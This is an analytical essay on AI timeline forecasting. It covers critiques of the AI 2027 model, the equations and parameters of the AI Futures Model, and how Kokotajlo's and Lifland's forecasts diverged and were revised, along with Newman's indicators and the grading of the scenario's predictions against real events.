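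Lifland and titotal disagreed less about what people should do than their tone suggests. Lifland mostly agreed with titotal about robust plans, and added that these should also work if AGI comes soon. He complained that titotal hadn't given a probability for AGI by 2030. The complaint is fair because someone choosing whether to prepare for early or late AGI needs at least a rough idea of how likely each is.

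### What a sceptic can learn from it

Several readers thought the model could convince only people who already expected rapid progress. One said that if forecasters choose a curve that is very sensitive to its parameters and then pick the parameters that feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Another defended the model as a check that the group's story was consistent with existing trends, but titotal's six forecasts show that this check is easy to pass.

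Johnson argued that two assumptions, the shrinking doubling times and the speed-up from AI research, almost completely determined the headline date. He also argued that the group should have presented them prominently instead of in an appendix.

A sceptic can use the model to see how much each assumption matters. With every parameter at its median, it predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential, so the choice of curve moves the date by 20 months. Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted everything else should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

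FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed estimates to the project, had a median of 2032. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, it argues that even when people choose the research direction, AI agents have to decide which approach to try, divide up the work and combine the results. It also warns that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

The model is much less useful to someone who doubts that performance on METR's tasks leads to automated research. Those tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and research often has neither. A commenter on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* thought superintelligence would more likely than not need at least one more technical breakthrough. The April model had no parameter for how long such a breakthrough might take, so this commenter could not have represented their main disagreement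 by changing the model's numbers.

### One distribution or a range of them

Another critic objected to the precision of the inputs. A forecaster with no good reason to choose between medians of 40 and 50 for some parameter would usually pick one number, perhaps 45, and put a wide distribution around it. This critic would instead keep every median from 40 to 50 and report the resulting range of forecasts, an approach called *imprecise probabilities*.

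A wide distribution cannot replace an imprecise forecast, because it still has a single median. Suppose T could be anywhere from 4.5 to 6 months and d anywhere from 0.9 to 0.92. A conventional forecaster decides how likely each combination is and reports one median for the infinite point. A forecaster with no reason to favour any combination can instead report that the median lies between 45 and 75 months.

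The critic argued that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it. Forecasters improve at predicting elections because they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody has had such feedback on predictions of superhuman coders. Someone replied that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual events. The critic answered that the forecast range should then widen gradually as events become more unusual. The critic was still willing to use intuition where it was clear, for example to reject 2060 as a median for AGI.

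Lifland accepted that nobody could determine the parameters precisely, but did not think this made the model less valuable. He thought such work was worthwhile because it gave people a new framework and showed the reasoning behind a forecast. Ranges can leave a decision open. If the student should skip law school when the chance of AGI during the course is above 20%, a range from 5% to 30% doesn't settle whether to enrol. The critic accepts this, and holds that both options are permissible when neither is better across the whole range.

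The critic has the better case on inputs like d. Lifland's two comparisons gave 0.93 and 0.7, and a single median hides how little reason there is to prefer either value. A forecaster could also easily report a range by running the parameterised model again with different medians. Publishing Lifland's, Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's forecasts side by side showed some of the uncertainty, though the spread among the three may be much narrower than the range any one of them could defend.

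### Where the five years came from

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model and compared the two. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model's superexponential run reached a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one reached it in December 2031. The group divided the difference of about five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI-assisted research before full coding automation | 2 years |
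| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's computing power and workforce | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two years in the first row have two causes. First, the old model overstated the effect of intermediate AI systems on research, about half because of the bug and half because Lifland chose an optimistic way to interpolate. Second, it left out diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, the rate of software progress doubled permanently. In Davidson's equation, which the group knew well, a one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily.

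titotal had attacked the superexponential curve hardest, but the group kept the curve and gave it more weight. The largest correction was to the equation for AI-assisted research, which titotal had called unjustified. These are still differences between two models by the same group, so they don't show how far either is from the truth.

Only about 0.6 years of the five-year change came from new measurements, which showed the 80% horizon growing more slowly than the old parameters implied. Most of the rest came from rethinking the equations and inputs. titotal's backward run also needed no new data, and the group could have done it before publication. The new model's simulations begin in 2012, so anyone can compare each run with what has already happened.

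## The AI Futures Model: one structure, several forecasters

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, runs on a website where visitors can change its parameters. Kokotajlo and Lifland each entered their own estimates, and each also published an all-things-considered forecast. They work in the same small organisation, helped build the model and look at much the same data, so comparing them is a good test of how far a shared model brings two forecasters into agreement.

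### From coding to superintelligence

The model has three stages, all governed by the same equations. In the coding stage, AI takes over more and more of a leading AI company's programming until the company has an *Automated Coder* (AC), meaning that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. (This is slightly easier to reach than the old superhuman coder, which also had to be very fast and cheap.) In the research-taste stage, AI gets better at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, until it is a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the final stage, AI improves itself, which either leads quickly to superintelligence or slows down until the company gets more chips.

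The model uses the 80% time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an AC needs. METR's chart gives the horizon by date. The model estimates how effective compute grew over the same period, plots the horizon against effective compute, and extends that curve to the horizon the user thinks an AC requires.

The share of coding tasks that AI can do then follows an S-shaped curve. The curve has to reach 100% at the AC's effective compute, and it has to match today's *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The labour on each coding task i is

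G(i) = L(i) + η(i) × C(i)

L is human labour, C is the compute that runs AI coders, and η is how efficiently those AIs do the task. η is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task needs, and grows after that. The model combines all the tasks into one quantity:

coding labour = (average of G(i)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

As in Davidson's model, a negative ρ means that the tasks left to people limit how much automating the rest can help. If unlimited AIs did half the tasks and all the human coders moved to the other half, coding labour would rise 2.8-fold. The model then takes the square root, which gives a factor of about 1.7, because ten coders working side by side achieve less than one coder working ten times as fast.

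Coders also need chips to run experiments. The rate at which the company gets through experiments is

X = (α × K^q + (1 − α) × N^q)^(1/q)

N is coding labour after the square root is taken, K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and α sets their relative weights. The median for q is −0.155, so a shortage of either coders or chips limits progress. The authors are very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90% range from 2-fold to 201-fold.

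Finally, research improves software:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

S is software efficiency, T is the company's research taste, and β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If research is defined as T × X, this is equivalent to Davidson's equation with r equal to 1/β. Effective compute is S multiplied by training compute. As it grows, AI automates a larger share of coding and its research taste improves, which starts the loop again.

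The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and Lifland estimates that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. The company's taste is the average over everyone, so it improves slowly while AI is replacing only the worst researchers, and faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement.

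Whether progress speeds up after the SAR depends mainly on β and the growth of taste. With Lifland's median parameters, each time software efficiency doubles, the company needs 24% more research effort to keep the same pace, but AI's taste improves by only 19%. If better taste were the only thing driving progress, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, taste improves fast enough that the doublings get shorter. Progress continues in the other simulations because the company keeps buying chips, and the median time from AC to superintelligence is about five years.

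### Which sliders matter

The model has 33 parameters, and the AI Futures Project puts five of them on the website's home page because they affect the results most. Three sliders largely determine when the AC arrives: how long the horizon currently takes to double, how much easier or harder each doubling gets (the d of the April 2025 model), and how long a horizon an AC requires. Once the AC arrives, the pace depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. The published sensitivity analysis also finds sizeable effects from how much better top researchers are than typical ones, how much research would slow with a tenth of the chips, and how much AI must improve beyond a SAR to match the best experts in every field.

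The slider for d has the largest effect. Thomas Kwa complains in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that it can move the AC from 2028 to 2049, but the effect depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's original parameters, changing to exponential growth (d = 1) moves the AC from 2029 to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every 4 months, as it had recently, the AC is in 2030.

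Kokotajlo doubted that anyone should change d without also changing other sliders. He interprets an AI's horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person, so he agrees with Lifland that growth must eventually be superexponential. Someone who prefers exponential growth therefore needs a different interpretation of the horizon, and probably a different requirement for the AC.

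One such person was a physicist who commented on the model's announcement. He estimated that a software engineer does perhaps ten years of actual coding in a 40-year career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and he thought even one month might be enough. Kokotajlo replied that this was a reasonable view and that the physicist could enter it by setting d to 1 and lowering the requirement. The two could then have very different slider settings but similar dates, so comparing the sliders one at a time would exaggerate their disagreement.

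One of the authors checked how the horizon sliders affect what happens after the AC. Starting from the default settings, he changed a single slider in each of two runs:

| Change | AC | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| d raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |

Both runs take four years and two months from AC to superintelligence. The horizon sliders do nothing except set the effective compute that an AC needs, so it doesn't matter which of them caused the delay. Two people who disagree about all three can therefore still agree on everything that follows, as long as their choices imply the same effective compute. (With default settings the AC arrives years earlier and the rest takes less time, because the model expects compute to grow more slowly in the 2040s.)

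### METR's eight-parameter version

Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to support a reliable estimate of d, so he built a version without it. It has eight parameters and took him about 15 hours. The main equations are

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log E½) )

f is the share of AI research that AI can do, L is human labour and C is compute. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, which is why L is divided by 1 − f. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v is how fast automation rises with effective compute. The exponents a and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute.

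Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of AI research in January 2026, and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. He also assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation would take a 4.5-fold to 67-fold improvement in software. The model's median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032, although he left out superexponential growth and any separate effect of research taste. Only β and v make much difference, and both need pessimistic values to push the date beyond 2036.

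METR takes this as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. It supports the equations, but is much weaker evidence for the inputs. Kwa described his parameter values as educated guesses, partly taken from other timeline models, and his forecast of compute after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. He also couldn't test his version on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

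The small model is still useful to someone who rejects the time horizon altogether, because they can no longer dismiss a date in the early 2030s just by citing d. They have to say which of Kwa's eight parameters is wrong.

### Kokotajlo's numbers and Lifland's

The table shows the parameters for which both forecasters have published comparable figures, and the model's December 2025 results for each forecaster.

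| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 80% horizon that an AC requires | 3 years | 125 years |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves (model's scale) | 3 | 2.1 |
| Taste of top researchers relative to the median | 4× | 3.7× |
| Model's median date for AC | 2029 | late 2030 |
| Adjustment | 1 year later | about 1.5 years later |
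| All-things-considered median for AC | 2030 | mid-2032 |

(Kokotajlo's two figures for taste come from August 2026. The website rounds Lifland's 125 years to 130.)

If "2029" and "2030" mean the middle of the year, the two all-things-considered forecasts are about two years apart. Different parameter values account for about a year and a half of that gap, and adjustments made outside the model account for the other six months. Most of the disagreement about the AC therefore comes from the parameter values, which anyone can examine.

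Their most striking difference is over the horizon an AC requires. Lifland's figure is 125 years of work, 42 times Kokotajlo's 3 years. Kokotajlo agreed with a critic that 125 years was "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the bottleneck. But the difference has little effect on timing, by a rough calculation with the previous section's formula for superexponential growth. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, with a doubling time of 5.5 months and Lifland's d of 0.92 for both men, the horizon reaches 3 years after 47 months and 125 years after 55, a gap of about eight months. With exponential growth, the gap would be 30 months.

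Lifland made his forecast later than the model's mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He had done the same with the previous model, though he thought the new one needed a smaller correction because the group had tested it better. He also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress more than it does in the model, where data improves in step with algorithms.

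Kokotajlo, by contrast, found it hard to believe that the AC was more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He decided that this intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model, then added a year, partly out of general caution. He also thought that the horizon had grown quickly since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and that they couldn't keep this up once it used most of their training compute. In the same post he mentioned private information, which nobody else could take into account, and said he expected it to shorten his forecast within a few months.

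### Disagreement after the Automated Coder

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were further apart for *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as December 2030 and Lifland's as January 2035. This four-year gap is about twice the gap for the AC.

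Lifland's adjustments also matter much more here. He put the AC about 18 months later than the model did, but TED-AI about 18 months earlier. This reduced the gap between his median dates for the two milestones from roughly five and a half years to about two and a half. He narrowed the gap because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy, all of which would increase computing power. A reader who only set the sliders to his values would see a gap more than twice as long as the one he expects.

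Kokotajlo also had doubts about the model's structure. In the model, a later AC tends to mean a slower takeoff. He thought the opposite might be true, because companies would have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then, and the method that finally worked might use them inefficiently at first, leaving a lot of room for improvement. He also wanted to think more about whether research might be limited by steps that must happen in sequence, however many chips are available. He concluded that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than evidence about parameter values, and he expected little such evidence in the following year.

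He was largely right about the structure. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to reflect that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better software, which slowed takeoff somewhat in both men's forecasts. But there was also some evidence about parameters, from early results of a test of research taste by P-Zero Research. They led Lifland to raise his rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and his figure for top researchers from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's estimates were already at or above those values, so he didn't change them. The test narrowed one disagreement and removed another because the two men had chosen different numbers for something researchers could measure.

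### Did the shared model bring them together?

The clarification also lists both men's earlier medians for AGI:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 years |

Nearly all the convergence happened before the AI Futures Model existed, and most of it before the AI 2027 model did. Most of the change was in Lifland's forecast. He lowered his median in 2022 after AI beat his forecasts on two benchmarks, and again in mid-2024, at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Later that year he moved it from 2035 to 2032, partly because of early versions of the AI 2027 model. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 and said his main reason was an argument from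 the same work. Building a model together therefore seems to have helped somewhat, but neither man can separate its effect from that of working together.

Since then the gap has stayed at a few years. By then, much of the remaining disagreement was about time horizons far longer than any METR can test, and about what happens after the AC. A few months of data were unlikely to settle either question.

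### The April 2026 revision

In December, Kokotajlo had listed what would change his forecast. He would shorten it if benchmark trends, especially the time horizon, kept up their pace or accelerated. Company revenue would count towards shorter timelines if it quadrupled in 2026, and towards longer ones if it only doubled. He also wanted better data on coding uplift. At the time, he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

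A reader asked how much a year of new data should reduce the authors' uncertainty. One author answered that it should fall on average, but that slow progress might increase it. In the model, compute and the workforce grow more slowly later on, so a more distant AC also has a wider range of possible dates.

The slowdown hadn't come by April. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), METR had released a new version of its measurements with a faster trend, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept to the fast pace seen since 2024. The two forecasters made these changes:

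| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5.5 to 4 months | 5.5 to 4.5 months |
| Required horizon | 3 years to 1 year | no change announced |
| Median for AC | late 2029 to mid-2028 | early 2032 to mid-2030 |

The shorter doubling times mostly reflect METR's measurements, and Kokotajlo had said in advance that continued fast growth would shorten his forecast. Choosing them still involved some judgement, since the two men chose different figures from the same measurements. The change to the required horizon was almost entirely judgement. Kokotajlo lowered it because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and he had not said beforehand what an AI would have to do for him to lower it.

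The superexponential formula can also show roughly how much each change mattered. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. With d at 0.92, the time from then until the AC would be:

| Required horizon | Doubling time 5.5 months | Doubling time 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 44 months | 32 months |
| 1 year | 41 months | 30 months |

The old settings give late 2029 and the new ones give mid-2028, which match Kokotajlo's published medians. The match is partly luck, because the formula ignores his adjustments, changes in compute growth and AI's help with research, and he may use a different d. On this rough calculation, most of the revision came from measurement. The faster doubling time accounts for 11 or 12 of the 14 or 15 months between the two dates, and the lower requirement accounts for about 3.

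The formula fits Lifland's update less well. His change in doubling time moves the date by about 10 months, but his forecast moved by more than a year and a half. The full model may explain the difference, because in it compute growth slows around the time he had expected the AC, so an earlier date would avoid some of the slowdown and save extra months. He may also have reduced his adjustment. The update doesn't break the shift down by cause.

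It listed other reasons for confidence in shorter timelines, including booming sales of coding agents and the predictions of some AI company researchers, but didn't give a number of months for any of them. Both medians for the AC moved by a similar amount, leaving them about two years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute warned about this pattern, in which evidence matters to two people without bringing their views closer together.

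### Git for forecasts

*We need Git for AI Timelines* appeared soon after the revision and used it as the main example. The essay objects that the whole explanation for Kokotajlo's lower requirement was the word "impressed". Readers couldn't find out what had impressed him or when between December and April he had changed his mind. The essay argues that a software team would never accept a code change with so little explanation.

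The essayist also thought quarterly updates were too slow. Five days after the revision, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had not yet tested. The essayist guessed that its 80% horizon would be between 180 and 240 minutes, compared with 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, which would imply a doubling time of 34 to 45 days.

The public files the essay proposes would be simple to set up in one shared repository. Each file would hold a full probability distribution. Readers could compare any two versions, and forecasters could explore a different scenario in a separate branch.

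Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he saw two differences from what his group already did: many forecasters would share one platform, and they would make small updates more often. He wrote that his group could update more often on its own by changing its website whenever it liked, and that he would consider it. But he wanted to keep the effort down and was wary of committing to something that might become a nuisance.

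His reply didn't address the essay's stronger complaint, the one about reasons. The essay says, without showing a calculation, that the lower requirement accounted for about half of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift. The rough figures above suggest about a fifth, or between a quarter and a third if growth is exponential. A published breakdown would have settled the matter, and the group could produce one by changing one parameter at a time and recording the resulting date.

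The case for frequent updates is weaker. A doubling time of 34 to 45 days comes from two models, one of which nobody had measured. One commenter objected that Mythos was a much larger model, so the jump might not happen again soon. Another commenter thought companies could keep making models larger for years. A forecaster who entered a new doubling time after every release would mostly be recording this kind of noise.

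### Whose forecast was it?

When the model came out, its website showed Lifland's parameters by default. Many people missed the note at the top left that said so. According to the AI Futures Project's January clarification, articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the default date was Kokotajlo's view. The *Guardian*'s headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity.

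The articles also compared different statistics. In the original story, 2027 was the group's *mode*, the single most likely year, while the new date came from running the model with every parameter at its median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its mode comes earlier than its median, so the comparison exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The forecasters accepted some of the blame because they hadn't prominently published their old medians or their new mode.

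Some careful readers made similar mistakes. One admirer of the group's work thought the headline was a delay from 2027 to 2031, and said such a large change had somewhat reduced trust in the group. Kokotajlo told another reader that for him the shift was more like 2027 to 2029, because he and Lifland preferred different settings.

The authors wrote to each publication. In the comments on the forum version of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), they said that only one had answered, and that it denied any error. They changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. The opening page now uses the numbers of the forecaster whom journalists usually quote, but it still shows one person's numbers first. Showing both men's dates side by side would have made their disagreement harder to miss.

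The other misunderstanding lasted longer and affected the forecasters themselves. Until August 2026 they hadn't clearly said whether they were predicting when an AC would actually appear, or when it would appear if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. The supplementary material implied that they had allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. The AI Futures Project admitted that in practice they hadn't thought much about such delays, and that some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their forecasts from then on would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

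The two kinds of forecast can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives an AC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to prevent that. The overall chance that an AC arrives by then is 35%. Someone making plans needs the 35% figure, but a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 50% figure, because it has to know what would happen if it didn't act.

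The new rule makes future forecasts easier to compare, but not past ones. Lifland might have made some allowance for regulation in his longer timelines that Kokotajlo left out of his, or the other way round. Part of the six months attributed to their adjustments could therefore come from forecasting slightly different events, and neither recorded enough at the time to say how much.

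## Written scenarios as lists of advance predictions

A forecaster can also choose indicators without equations, by writing out how the next few years would go and noting what people should be able to see if that happens. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), the blogger Steve Newman wrote two such scenarios, one slow and one fast, and looked for the differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people at a competitive cost in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs that appear in the meantime.

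### Newman's two paths

In the slow story, larger models bring smaller improvements because good training data is running out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, keep getting better, but only at self-contained tasks with clear right answers. People hand these tasks to AI and do the rest of their work themselves, so someone who hands over half the job can at most double their output. AI agents, which are supposed to pursue a goal by themselves for hours or days, lose track of their plans and fall for scams. Fixing this takes breakthroughs that come only every few years. By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but society is still recognisable.

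In the fast story, AI-generated training data works well, so companies can turn computing power directly into progress. AI speeds up producing that data and then does most of the work of running experiments. New techniques let models keep notes on a long project and learn from experience, and agents come into wide use in 2026. Even in this story, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. Getting from GPT-4 to o3 had taken about two years and one major breakthrough. He thought AGI needed several more breakthroughs, so he allowed at least twice as long.

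He drew these indicators from the comparison:

| Indicator | What people should see on the fast path |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Lasting gains that spread to tasks without clear right answers |
| Work outside the chat window | AI drafts a marketing campaign after finding the material in a company's files |
| Robustness | Fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery |
| Agents | Wide use on the open internet, with plans that hold together for hours |
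| Long tasks | Users find longer and longer jobs worth the wait and the cost |
| Ordinary users | AI adapts to a workplace as a new employee would, so use spreads beyond enthusiasts |
| Scaling | A larger model that is better at many things at once, preferably by the end of 2025 |
| Capital spending | Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically |
| Breakthroughs | At least one new technique a year as important as reasoning models |

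On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. He thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but left it off the list because he doubted that outsiders would be able to see the answer. (Anthropic has since published measurements of it.)

### Why he preferred these to benchmarks

People usually test AI on self-contained tasks with objective answers, because those are the easiest to mark. But Newman's slow story also includes increasingly impressive benchmark results, so we can't tell from high scores which story is coming true. It is more useful to track whether agents can cope with a company's messy files, because the two stories differ on that.

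In an earlier essay, Newman set out four requirements for a good milestone. It should be clear and easy to evaluate, mark something important, measure what people actually care about, and be impossible to meet through a fluke or a trick. The bar exam fails the third requirement. A person who passes probably has most of the skills a lawyer needs, but GPT-4 passed without the memory or reliability to practise law. "AI publishes a book" fails the fourth, because a program did so in 1984 with a collection of near-nonsense that was interesting only because a computer had written it.

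One milestone he liked was for AI to resolve a given share of the open requests on public software projects, with the projects' maintainers deciding whether to accept the work. The requests are real work, and forecasters can set the share as high as they like. But once AI has resolved the easier requests, only the harder ones will remain, so the measured share could fall even as AI improves.

His 2025 list covers important observations but defines them poorly. One test was whether o3 "consistently wows people", which people could easily disagree about. He set few thresholds and didn't say how likely each observation was on either path, so even someone who agrees with the whole list has to decide how far a partial success should move their forecast.

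### Four of the indicators in 2026

Capital spending is the easiest to check. The largest cloud companies' capital spending quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That growth of roughly 60% a year clearly fits the fast path.

The evidence on scaling is mixed. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but a six-year average can include a year with no growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that no company had carried out a substantially larger training run in 2025 than the one behind GPT-4.5, released that February, though they were very unsure. After reasoning models arrived, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, still rose by about 14 points a year.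 This is consistent with Newman's fast story, in which AI improves mainly through better data and training methods while models stay the same size or shrink, so a larger model is an odd requirement for the fast path.

Evidence about real-world use is mixed. In a discussion on his blog, Second Thoughts, Newman put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion, so plenty of users must find the cost worthwhile. Productivity studies collected in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found gains of 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output. Gains were smaller on tasks that need deeper reasoning, as in Newman's slow story. However, such studies take time to carry out and publish, so they may understate what newer models can do.

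The hardest development to check is whether reasoning has spread to tasks without clear answers. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead reports early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate. The test used tasks with verifiable answers, so it doesn't show the progress Newman asked for on tasks without them, even though research taste seems like the kind of skill he had in mind.

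### Turning a story into a speed

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander remarked that someone who missed the scenario's publication date could mistake it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group sought clarity by filling the story with dated numbers that anyone could check.

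Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025 the following February. Their method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the story to match. They express the speed as a *pace of progress* multiplier. For a level that the real world has reached, this is roughly

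pace = months the scenario took to reach the level / months it really took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. Counting to the end of each month gives 3 months in the story and 7 in reality, so events moved at 3/7, or 43%, of the scenario's pace. Lifland later gave the group's own figure as 44%. Counting to the start of each month gives 2/6, or 33%, so the exact days noticeably affect the score for a prediction this early.

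With data up to the end of 2025, the overall pace came out at about 65%. The individual scores varied enormously:

| Metric | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue | about 116% |
| 80% time horizon | 104% or 66%, depending on the curve |
| Computing power | mostly on pace |
| Leading company's valuation | 44% |
| AI's speed-up of software research | 17% |

(The revenue figure follows from Lifland's statement that revenue and valuation averaged 80%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.)

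### How the average depends on what goes into it

The group first averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66% depending on the method. Combining the 15 predictions one by one gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 95%, for instance, the other eight would need to average only about 58% for a mean of 75%.

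Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and they can track capability directly. That is a good reason, but someone using the other average could report from the same data that the world was moving at 84% of the scenario's speed.

The time-horizon score depends on which prediction is used. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical run in which the timeline model reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66% as fast as the curve on the group's widely shared graph, which contained an error. The predictions for the end of 2026 also differ, by a factor of about 17. At the scenario's pace, the old timeline model implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, while a trajectory the group built by hand in the new model implies about one working year. Both horizons are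 far longer than METR can reliably measure with its current tasks.

The 17% for research speed-up measures progress from the story's starting point, which the group now thinks was too high. Newman took it to mean that AI was providing only 17% of the predicted speed-up, and Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected him on Second Thoughts. The group lowered its estimate of the starting point after the scenario came out, when METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story had the speed-up factor rising from 1.2 to 1.4 in a year, and that the group now thinks it rose from 1.05 to 1.23. The factor would then be only 0.03 above the story's starting point, or 15% of the expected 0.2 rise, even though it had risen by 0.18, or 90% of that amount, from the revised starting point.

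Kokotajlo therefore thought the group had been harsh on itself, since the slope was close to what the group had expected. The low score still matters, because a company that starts with less help from AI will take longer to reach any given speed-up. Newman considered this the most important part of the forecast, and it also has the worst data. One author told a reader on the AI Futures Project blog that the group really wished it had better estimates.

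Benchmarks have clearer numbers, but people disagreed about those too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025), by an outside reader, compared the story with events and concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September. The group had predicted scores of 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and 82%.

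Commenters objected to both comparisons. OSWorld's developers had replaced the original test with a corrected version, on which one older model scored 8 points higher and another 7 points lower. The SWE-bench score came from running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best. Lifland and Kokotajlo used a score of 74.5% for mid-2025 and called progress on SWE-bench surprisingly slow. That score was a gain of 2.5 points from a starting point of 72%, and they had expected a gain of 13. The reader's figure of 80% for the same model would make the gain 8 points. Forecasters in a survey that the grading cites were also too optimistic about SWE-bench, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81%.

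### From 65% to as much as 90%

In July 2026 the group added a note to the grading that new data put the pace at about 75%. The August update gives a range of 70–90%, depending on which metrics are used and how they are averaged.

Some of this rise reflects real changes, including revenue moving further ahead of the story. A few months after the February grading, Lifland judged that valuations were also about on trend, close to the story's $1 trillion for April 2026. He relied on private share trading and reports of new fundraising, while a reader who accepted only official figures put OpenAI at $852 billion. A metric that can go from 44% to roughly 100% within months is a poor guide to the underlying speed of AI progress.

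The group also changed its method, dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which were mostly accurate. This makes sense for forecasting, because old predictions are weak evidence of the current pace, but it means that the 65% and the 70–90% are averages over different sets of predictions. Lifland and colleagues don't give the August figure under the February rules, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from faster progress.

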